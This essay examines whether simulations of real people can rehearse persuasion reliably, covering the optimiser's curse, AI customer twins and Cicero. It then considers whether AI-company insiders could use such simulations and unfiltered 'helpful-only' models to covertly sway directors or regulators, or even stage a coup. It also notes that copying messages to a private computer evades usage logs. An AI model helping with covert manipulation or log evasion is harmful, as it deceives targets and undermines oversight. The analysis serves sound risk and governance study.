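Suppose two pitches both deserve a 6, and the simulation rates each one point too high or one point too low, at random. At least one will score 7 in three cases out of four, so the winner scores 6.5 on average. The winner's score is too high on average, even though each pitch's score is correct on average, because a pitch is more likely to win when it is overrated. This is called the optimiser's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to Smith and Winkler's 2006 work.

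The curse grows with the number of strategies tested. With 1,000 strategies, ten runs each and the values used above, the winner will score about 5.0 points above the average strategy. Of those points, 2.1 are real, 2.1 come from bias and 0.8 come from run noise. In general, the real share of the apparent advantage is r², which is 42% here and would be 4% at an r of 0.2.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much noise inflates the winning strategy's score. If a score has a typical error of σ in one run, the winner of K strategies after m runs each is overrated by at most (σ/√m) × √(2 ln K) on average. For 10,000 strategies, 100 runs each and a σ of 2, the limit is 0.86 points. It covers only measurement noise, so a low limit doesn't rule out bias.

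An inflated score does not by itself lead the user to pick the wrong strategy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that someone who picks the best option tested in a randomised experiment loses nothing, however wrong the estimate of its value. The inflation matters when the user decides whether to act at all. If approaching a director carries a risk equivalent to losing three points, an apparent gain of 5.0 seems to justify the approach even though the real gain is only 2.1.

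Refining a single pitch over many rounds brings the same problem. Hu and Tang studied this by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best if it beat the current one. When the versions were scored on 16 test items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on fresh items. With 256 test items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

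After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. Suppose a revision makes a pitch one point worse and the score has a typical error of one point. The revision will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its score will be too high by 1.53 points on average, by Hu and Tang's formula, so the user will see a gain of about half a point even though the pitch got one point worse. If the user went through many such revisions, each one they accepted would look like an improvement, but the pitch would keep getting worse.

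Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting changes, but over whole runs these did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average inflation, although a single estimate was still off by about six points. Those items came from the real task, and a person rehearsing an approach to a director has no equivalent. New runs of the simulation would have the same flaws as the earlier ones.

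### When the search finds the simulator's flaws

A simulation's bias is more dangerous in a search for the best pitch than in an ordinary prediction. A flaw that affects one pitch in a thousand hardly matters in a test of three pitches, but a test of 10,000 will include about ten affected pitches. If the flaw raises their scores enough, one of them will rank first.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which the whole predicted gain is an illusion. The real outcome peaks below the maximum level of treatment and falls to zero at the maximum. A simple model that fits most of the range does not capture this fall, so the search picks the maximum, where the model predicts a result about as good as the true best. The example has no random noise. The error arises because the search picks a level of treatment where the model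 has little data.

The same could happen with persuasive writing. Simulated posters on ChangeMyView gave too much weight to credentials and to echoes of their own wording, so a search over thousands of letters to an official might pick one full of the writer's credentials and the official's own phrases, which she could find pompous and slightly creepy. In the moot court study, simulated justices rarely objected when an advocate baited them with political talking points, so a search might also pick an argument that would enrage a real judge.

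The selection formula doesn't fully capture this danger because it assumes bell curves. Extreme errors may be more common than a bell curve implies, and a large search is especially likely to find them. Hu and Tang's data included occasional catastrophic rewrites, and in such cases the bell-curve version of their model overstated how reliable selection was. A strategy that scores far above all the others deserves suspicion, particularly if it is unlike anything people have tried on the real target.

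### A bank and a board game

The largest real test of this kind involved about 330,000 of one bank's customers. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two field experiments by researchers at Columbia Business School and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reported in a September 2026 working paper. One experiment offered credit cards, and the other asked customers to have their salaries paid into the bank. The bank's existing models helped choose which customers to contact. AI twins built from customers' account and spending records then helped choose how to present the offer, and the researchers compared the results with those of the bank's usual messages.

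Sign-ups rose by 6% for the credit card and 25% for the salary transfer. These are relative increases, so if 2% of customers would normally have moved their salaries, 2.5% would have done so with the new process. The credit card result was only marginally significant, even in a study this large.

The experiments don't show how much the twins contributed, because customers in the personalised group also received more varied messages. Some of the new messages may have been better than the usual one for everybody. To isolate the twins' effect, the bank would need a third group that received the same messages, shuffled between customers. If the twins modelled individuals accurately, matched messages would do better than shuffled ones. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the paper's first 12 authors, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

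Even so, this is better evidence than a simulated score, because it comes from the choices of real customers. It is also one of the few such tests. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how well digital twins predict reactions to companies' new advertisements and claims.

Training a model on actual responses has also produced modest gains. *LCM-Promo* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on an online retailer's records to predict how large a discount each customer needs. In a live test on customers who had stopped buying, the model raised sales conversions by 1% and cut the cost of promotions by 6% compared with the existing system. The retailer then adopted it for all such customers. The retailer had logs of how customers had responded to earlier discounts, which a company lobbying a regulator for the first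 time wouldn't have.

An older example comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Players can lie, and it is hard to win without allies. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that combined a language model for writing messages with a planner that predicted what the other players would do.

A planner that expects perfect play will misjudge people, who have habits and make mistakes. Meta's researchers therefore trained a model to imitate moves from past human games and kept the planner's predictions close to it:

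P(a) ∝ H(a) × exp(V(a)/λ)

H(a) is the probability that a human would choose move a, V(a) is the estimated value of that move to the player, and a larger λ keeps the prediction closer to human habits. Suppose people in a certain position stay loyal to an ally 80% of the time and betray her 20% of the time, and betrayal is worth one unit more. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of betrayal is about 40%. With λ at 0.25, it is 93%, because the prediction gives more weight to the value of each move. Cicero repeatedly predicted everyone's moves this way and chose its own move in response.

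Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Planning with human-like models of other players can therefore be part of a system that beats real people, even in a game that involves negotiation.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games for a 2024 follow-up, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. The original result therefore doesn't show that Cicero's predictions made it persuasive. Diplomacy also has fixed rules, a visible board and a clear score, and Meta had records of more than 100,000 human games to learn from. Cicero predicted how people play in a given position after a given conversation, but it had no model of the specific person behind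 each account.

### Making rehearsal more reliable

Testing a strategy on different simulators can show that a result depends on arbitrary choices. Zhu and colleagues tested revisions to an engagement letter, the contract between a professional firm and its client. Simulated clients on GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all preferred a version with new payment and liability terms to one that changed only liability. With GPT, acceptance was 17.25 percentage points higher for the combined version than for the liability-only version. When the researchers removed the client descriptions, it was 15.50 points lower. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the missing descriptions may not fully explain the reversal. A firm that ran only one of the prompts would not have known that the ranking could reverse.

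The three models could still share a mistake about how clients read contracts, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the letters on real clients. They present their results as hypotheses for human studies. The size of an effect also varied more between models than its direction did. In one simulation, a car assistant satisfied more of the users' preferences when users volunteered them, and the increase ranged from 18 to 44 percentage points depending on the model.

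Small tests on real people are more useful, and a simulation can help decide where to use them. *AI marketing needs customer evidence and human judgement, researchers say* (Salvador, 2026) describes a method that uses 3.3 million observations of 34 past campaigns to predict how well a new marketing email will work. The method converts each email into numbers that represent its meaning and links them to what customers did. When a new email is too different in meaning from anything the company has sent before, the method gives no prediction and marks the email for a real test.

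A birthday greeting was among the strategies the model couldn't judge, yet it had the strongest effect on spending of all. A user who discarded that whole group would have missed it. A general model's confidence also can't replace a record of what worked. When the same researchers asked an AI model to choose its own five best emails, it chose ones that their method predicted would do poorly.

Real results can also correct simulated ones. In its simplest form, a researcher averages the twins' answers over a large group, then adds the average difference between real and simulated answers in a smaller group of people who were asked:

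corrected average = average simulated answer + average (real answer − simulated answer)

If the twins' average support for a plan is 70%, and people in the smaller group are 15 points less supportive than their own twins, the corrected estimate is 55%. Wang and colleagues found that such calibration can reduce the average error, but that with limited samples of real answers, it often didn't make the estimates reliably more precise. Calibration also can't add information about individuals that the twins lack. Subtracting 15 points from every pitch doesn't change their ranking. To improve the ranking, the user needs real reactions to several different pitches.

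Measuring r takes even more. Suppose a campaign tries 20 messages on real voters and finds a correlation of 0.5 between the simulated scores and the true effects. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the simulation could be nearly worthless or very good. Testing each message on only a few voters would add noise. The optimiser's curse can also inflate the winner's score in a small real test, so the user should retest the winner on new people before relying on that score.

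When real tests are impossible, the user can look for a plan that works acceptably under many plausible reactions. Suppose three simulations of a director rate one pitch 9, 9 and 2, and another 7, 6 and 6. The first pitch has the higher average, 6.7 against 6.3, but if the third simulation is right, the director may refuse to meet again. The second is probably the better choice if the user gets only one chance. A search is also less able to produce such a plan by exploiting a flaw, because every simulation would need to have that flaw. However, the user will sometimes reject an unusual idea that would have done best, like the birthday email.

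### Moves that happen only once

The bank could compare hundreds of thousands of customers, and Cicero could play again the next day, but a takeover bid or a private appeal to a minister usually happens once. The target remembers the first attempt and may warn others, so a second attempt isn't a fresh test. Even asking a few directors for their reactions can reveal the plan to the people it is meant to influence.

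The user also never sees what the rejected strategies would have achieved. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) raises this problem about simulations of government policy. A minister who agrees after a rehearsed appeal might have agreed to any polite letter, and the appeal might still have been the best of the thousand even if she refuses.

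Suppose a good simulation predicts yes-or-no decisions correctly 80% of the time and a useless one 50%, and a user initially thinks theirs is equally likely to be either. After one correct prediction, the chance that the simulation is good rises only to 62%. The user needs seven correct predictions in a row to pass 95%. Showing that one argument works better than another is even harder.

It helps somewhat to test on substitutes, as when a company tries its pitch on retired directors or a campaign asks former officials to play the current ones. But a correction based on substitutes carries over only if the real targets differ from their simulations in the same way the substitutes differ from theirs. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they applied a correction from one group of survey respondents to another, and they could not check the result because the second group had never answered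 the questions. Luo and colleagues also want someone other than the party that commissions a simulation to validate it, which is hard to do while keeping the plan secret.

Some political influence strategies can be tested repeatedly on real people. A lobbyist may raise similar bills with dozens of legislators, and an anonymous campaign can send different messages to thousands of officials and see who replies. A failed attempt does them little harm and provides real data for the next one. Rehearsal should become reliable sooner in these cases than for a single approach to a director whose vote decides a merger.

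## Would an insider at an AI developer gain more than others?

An insider who rehearses an approach to a director runs into the same problems as anyone else. The simulation is biased, the winning strategy looks better than it is, and the real approach happens only once. But the insider may have a stronger model, more computing power, private records, freedom from usage limits and better secrecy. Some of these advantages would make a simulation more accurate, while others would only make it faster or harder to discover.

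### The argument that insiders could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main version of this argument in the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. The leaders of an AI developer can use its newest models before anyone else. If those models are better than any human at strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and the company can run huge numbers of copies, a handful of people will have expert help that nobody else has. They could use it to outmanoeuvre rivals and officials, gaining power until they could stage a coup.

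The report treats strategy and persuasion as general abilities, so the argument doesn't depend on simulating anyone. For example, a model can advise on a boardroom fight as a consultant would, without imitating any of the directors.

Later research supports the part about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade 6,923 participants in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject,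 while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that cheap persuasion by AI models could concentrate influence in whoever has access to the best models or, if everyone has access, in the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that it could also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

Their experiments are weaker evidence for an insider advantage and no evidence that simulation helps. Outsiders could also use the models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models followed a general instruction to provide information and didn't rehearse on simulated participants. Their advantage seems to have come from volume, since the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters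 who had received extra coaching. An insider speaking at a board meeting would also be limited to human speed, but could avoid that limit by writing a long memo.

The coaching was a kind of rehearsal. In two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said instead. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could be due to chance. So an insider who has to make the case in person may not be able to acquire much of a model's persuasiveness.

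Directors and officials may also be harder to persuade than these participants were. The AI's advantage over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The participants were all talking to strangers, while a director usually knows the person pitching to her and may already distrust him.

### An unreleased model

Developers use their models internally before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. For some models, then, an insider's lead may last much longer than a few weeks.

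That lead may help little with simulation, though. Two years of newer models raised the normalised accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview twins by only about two points. At that rate, a six-week lead would add about a tenth of a percentage point. The true rate may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to make a difference in a meeting with one director.

A fair objection is that none of the published twin studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, let alone an unreleased one. Progress may also be uneven, and a much stronger model might infer a director's priorities from a few remarks that today's models ignore. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers compare internal models with public ones on how much they help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A developer could settle the objection with little effort by running the same comparison on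 a twin study with new, unpublished answers and reporting the difference.

Even if the difference turned out to be small, the unreleased model might be a better strategist. It could find an overlooked clause in the company's bylaws, or notice that two directors' demands are compatible. Such an advantage in strategy would support Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument without any simulation.

### More computing power

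Extra runs can't remove a simulation's bias, and longer reasoning has barely improved accuracy so far. James Tillman argues that more computing power may help more in future, writing in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works. Suppose 99% of the computing power used to train a model went on tasks that each took at most N operations. If the model keeps improving when it gets 100 or 1,000 times N for a single task, it shows what Tillman calls compute extrapolation. For example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero trained with 1,600 simulations per move but kept improving when it ran more during play. Tillman thinks AI labs began to master compute extrapolation in language models only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

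Tillman expects the effect to be strongest where incremental progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics or hacking. Persuading a director is a poor fit because, while a proof can be checked, the insider has only the simulated director to judge whether the 400th draft of a letter is better than the 399th, and the search will exploit the simulation's mistakes. Tillman also expects compute extrapolation to spread as models learn to detect finer differences in quality. If they learn to do that for persuasive writing, computing power will become a bigger advantage. For now, a lobbying firm can afford thousands of short runs, and running more than that mostly gives the insider a more precise version of the same biased answer.

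### Private records and direct knowledge

Better information about the target is the advantage most likely to raise accuracy. Ahn and colleagues' figures for Twin-2K-500 allow a rough comparison between a better method and better data. The last column converts these figures into the chance of correctly telling which of two people favours a proposal more, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

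| Basis of the prediction | Variance in deviations explained | Ranks two people correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with hundreds of the person's other answers | 5% | 57% |
| Conventional model with similar records, trained on other people's answers | 15% | 63% |
| The person's own answer to the same question, four weeks earlier | 37% | 71% |
| Perfect knowledge of the person's stable views | 61% | 79% |

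The 37% comes from the stable share of the variance. If 61.2% of the variance persists, answers on the two occasions correlate at 0.612, and 0.612 squared is 0.37. The conventional model is a very rough proxy for a stronger language model that gets more out of the same record. It does considerably worse than knowing what the person said a month earlier.

An insider with access to a director's messages may find one in which she told a colleague that she would oppose any deal that moved the head office. The insider could then plan around her objection with little need to simulate her. A language model would be useful for finding that message among 50,000 others, but that is a search task.

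No study here tested simulations built from private messages, and having more text doesn't guarantee a better simulation. In the Facebook study by Di Cursi and colleagues, a user's trait scores helped GPT-4 more than the user's posts did. By analogy, someone who has worked with a director for five years might write a better persona of her than software could extract from her speeches.

An insider's simulation of a colleague will also contain the insider's mistakes about that colleague. If the insider wrongly believes that a director cares most about her reputation, the simulated director will respond well to appeals to reputation, and repeated rehearsals will seem to confirm the mistake.

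Private records also help only with certain targets, because the insider's company has its own directors' messages but not those of a rival's directors or a regulator. This advantage isn't specific to AI developers either, since an executive at a shipping company may also be able to access its email server.

An AI developer does have one unusual source of data in what people type into its chatbot. An official who uses it to draft speeches or think through her doubts leaves a record of what her public statements omit. Mehri and colleagues have shown how to turn conversations with an AI assistant into a description of the user. Whether an insider could access the official's conversations depends on the company's privacy rules and how well it enforces them.

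### Usage limits and secrecy

A public chatbot may refuse to help manipulate a named person, and its provider may limit how many requests a customer can make. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers' staff sometimes use "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters of the public versions. The insider can use such a model to run rehearsals that a public model would refuse, but the lack of filters doesn't make the simulated director any more like the real one.

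An insider might gain more from access to a raw model, one that hasn't been trained to be a helpful assistant. That training seems to make a model behave less like a person, so a raw model could play a stubborn official more convincingly. But outsiders can download raw versions of some open models, and nobody seems to have tested whether raw models imitate named people better.

Secrecy keeps the target from preparing, but it probably also makes the simulation less accurate. The insider can't ask the director's friends whether the simulation sounds like her, test a draft on her colleagues or hire an independent evaluator.

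### What an insider could use it for

Four uses seem most likely. Their order here is a judgement about how well the evidence supports them, and nobody has compared them directly.

An insider has little advantage over anyone with a commercial chatbot in anticipating objections, because the simulation doesn't have to closely resemble the real person. The user can judge each objection on its merits, and an irrelevant one wastes only a few minutes. Most of the moot court simulators touched on more than half of the issues the real justices raised, and better models now exist.

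Choosing among messages comes second, but only for large audiences, because models predict a message's average effect much better than its effect on one person. Researchers disagree about how much tailoring adds. Teeny, interviewed for Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, thinks companies could potentially tailor a message to one person as precisely as a seller "with all the information possible". In a blog post summarising experiments on political persuasion, the researcher Lukasz Olejnik reports that personalisation had limited effects in practice and that the density of information mattered more. Those experiments can't rule out a larger effect for someone with a target's private messages, but given their results, people who expect one need to provide evidence for it.

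Finding the swing member of a board comes third. Simulations of legislators predict votes well, but often no better than party line alone, and directors have no party line. Private records could help a great deal, but an experienced chair would probably call each director and ask instead.

Forecasting a chain of moves comes last. If a simulation predicts each move correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five moves in a row right 33% of the time and ten in a row 11%. The user may not need every move to be right, but one early mistake can make the rest of the forecast irrelevant.

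Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona", which is a problem because what happens in a group often depends on how its members differ. In a number-choosing game, GPT-4 matched people's favourites (33, 50 and 66) but picked other numbers far less often than people did. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 recent simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly checked whether the simulated people varied enough. Most of those that did found less variation than among real people.

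A threshold model, which Wu and colleagues trace to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows why this matters. Suppose each of ten directors will back a plan once enough others have. One needs nobody else, the next needs one other supporter, the next needs two, and so on up to nine. The first director's support brings in the second, which brings in the third, until all ten back the plan. If the director who needed one other supporter needs two instead, the first director backs the plan and nobody follows, even though the average number of supporters required has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If a simulation gave every director that average, nobody would back the plan.

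Private records could help an insider most with the tasks where simulations are least reliable, such as finding the swing member and following a chain of moves. They add little to a list of objections.

### When the target responds

A director who learns that a colleague has rehearsed on a simulation of her may refuse to discuss the plan, however good the argument. The scores would then be useless, because the simulation didn't account for her finding out.

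Even a small chance of discovery can cancel out the benefit. Suppose rehearsal raises the chance that she agrees from 50% to 55%, but discovery would lower it to 10%. With a 10% risk of discovery, the overall chance that she agrees is 50.5% (0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 10%). If the risk is above about 11%, the insider would do better not to rehearse. Anyone who builds the simulation, exports her messages or reads the logs could tell her.

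We don't know how strongly people would react to such a discovery. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But learning that a colleague has been practising on a copy of you built from your emails is much more alarming than learning that AI wrote a letter.

Targets can also make themselves harder to predict. If a regulator can inspect only one of two sites and chooses by tossing a coin, a company that wants to move its problems to the site she won't inspect can't use a simulation to predict her choice more than half the time. A negotiator can instead sound more stubborn in public than she is, so that an insider who simulates her from her public statements will expect more resistance than she will actually give.

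The target may also run simulations, and may even have better material to base them on. The head of a large AI company has often given many hours of interviews, while an outside director may have given none. If both sides simulate each other, each has to predict the other's simulation results and how the other will respond to them. Cicero was built using an archive of human Diplomacy games that could guide such predictions, but no comparable archive exists for takeover battles.

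Delaying the vote is a simpler defence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Few boards can wait ten months, and the study doesn't show how much of the effect disappears in the first week, but a delay at least gives the board time to check the claims and hear from the other side. Checking matters because participants in the study could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive.

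### Consent and access to private data

Accurate simulations of people can serve opposite purposes. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a simulated crowd could help event organisers plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause as much harm as possible. They argue that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, and that the people affected should help choose the scenarios, check the results against their own experience and have a formal chance to contest how others interpret the results.

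For one named director, participation could mean giving written permission, seeing what material went into the simulation, trying it herself and being able to have it deleted. Participants in a study of AI clones cited by Olteanu and colleagues raised worries ranging from misrepresentation to exploitation, and these steps would address some of them. The director could also correct the simulation, which might make it more accurate.

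Someone planning a secret approach won't ask for consent, so a consent rule would help mainly by making secret use a clear violation. An engineer asked to build the tool would then have grounds to refuse. The rule would be nearly impossible to enforce for simulations built from public material, because anyone can paste a minister's speeches into a chatbot. A ban would mostly stop students, journalists and campaigners who obey it.

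Private material is easier to protect because it is already behind access controls. A developer could forbid staff from using colleagues' emails, chats and meeting recordings, or customers' conversations with its chatbot, to simulate those people without their consent. Delaney and colleagues list "multi-party authorization", which requires more than one person to approve a sensitive operation, among the safeguards that developers should report. A developer could require it for exports of anyone's messages. One of the approvers should be someone the requester can't fire, since the requester may be the chief executive.

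### Logs and independent review

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators whether they log all use of their internal models and look for unusual patterns. They also want developers to report how many people have each level of access, including access to helpful-only versions. They suggest keeping these reports confidential, because the details would help a malicious insider evade detection.

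Thousands of rehearsals involving the same named person would be a warning sign, especially if the prompts contained private material. Automatic monitoring would still flag many innocent users. Suppose 1,000 employees rehearse a presentation or a difficult conversation in a month, while one runs a secret campaign against a director. A monitor that catches 90% of such campaigns and wrongly flags 2% of innocent users would produce about 20 false alarms that month and at most one real one. A reviewer could easily read all 21 cases, but 20 of them would contain somebody's private preparation for a conversation at work.

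Some of those employees may be preparing to complain about the company's executives. If managers can read the logs, these employees will stop rehearsing or switch to personal accounts that nobody can monitor. The reviewers should therefore report to someone outside management. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer are well placed to do this review, but only if their agreement covers what staff do with the models as well as what the models do on their own.

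An insider can also avoid the logs of model use by copying a director's messages onto a private computer and running an open model there. The simulation might be nearly as accurate, since accuracy depends more on the private messages than on the model. A record of who exported the messages would show the copying.

### What existing rules cover

Existing rules on internal use mostly concern catastrophes. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but neither law sets a minimum standard for their plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for protection against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves, but it binds only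 the companies that signed it. A secret campaign to win a board vote would hardly count as a catastrophe under any of these rules, even if it changed who controlled a leading AI developer.

Developers' own policies had a similar focus when Delaney and colleagues reviewed them in April 2026. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders. Delaney and colleagues list three harms under insider threats: sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse such as weapons development or cyberattacks, and theft of model weights. A developer could add covert influence over its own board or regulators to that list without building a new reporting system.

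### Equal access for boards and regulators

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. A board with the same model as management could ask it for the strongest objections to management's proposal. Finding objections is the best-supported use of simulation, and it doesn't require simulating a specific person.

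Even with equal access, management would still have more time, staff and knowledge of the company. It might also control the board's copy of the model, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could favour one side by deciding what their models will argue for. A board that relies on its own company's model to criticise management should at least check the answers against a competitor's. Regulators' questions would also reveal what they are investigating, so they would need access that the developer can't monitor, which conflicts with the case for logging everything.

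### The cost to legitimate preparation

Most rehearsal is harmless, and some of it helps people with little power. A lawyer who can't afford a moot court can practise on simulated judges, and an employee can prepare to ask a difficult boss for a raise. Uber's teams practised on Dara AI with no sign that this harmed Khosrowshahi. A rule requiring consent for every imitation of a real person would make all of this harder, but an insider with a private computer could ignore the rule.

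A narrower rule would let staff rehearse freely with generic characters or with simulations built from public material. They would need the target's consent to use private messages, and large numbers of runs against one named person would require an independent review. The employee could still practise asking for a raise, but an executive who wanted to test 10,000 pitches on a simulation built from a director's emails would have to ask the director first.
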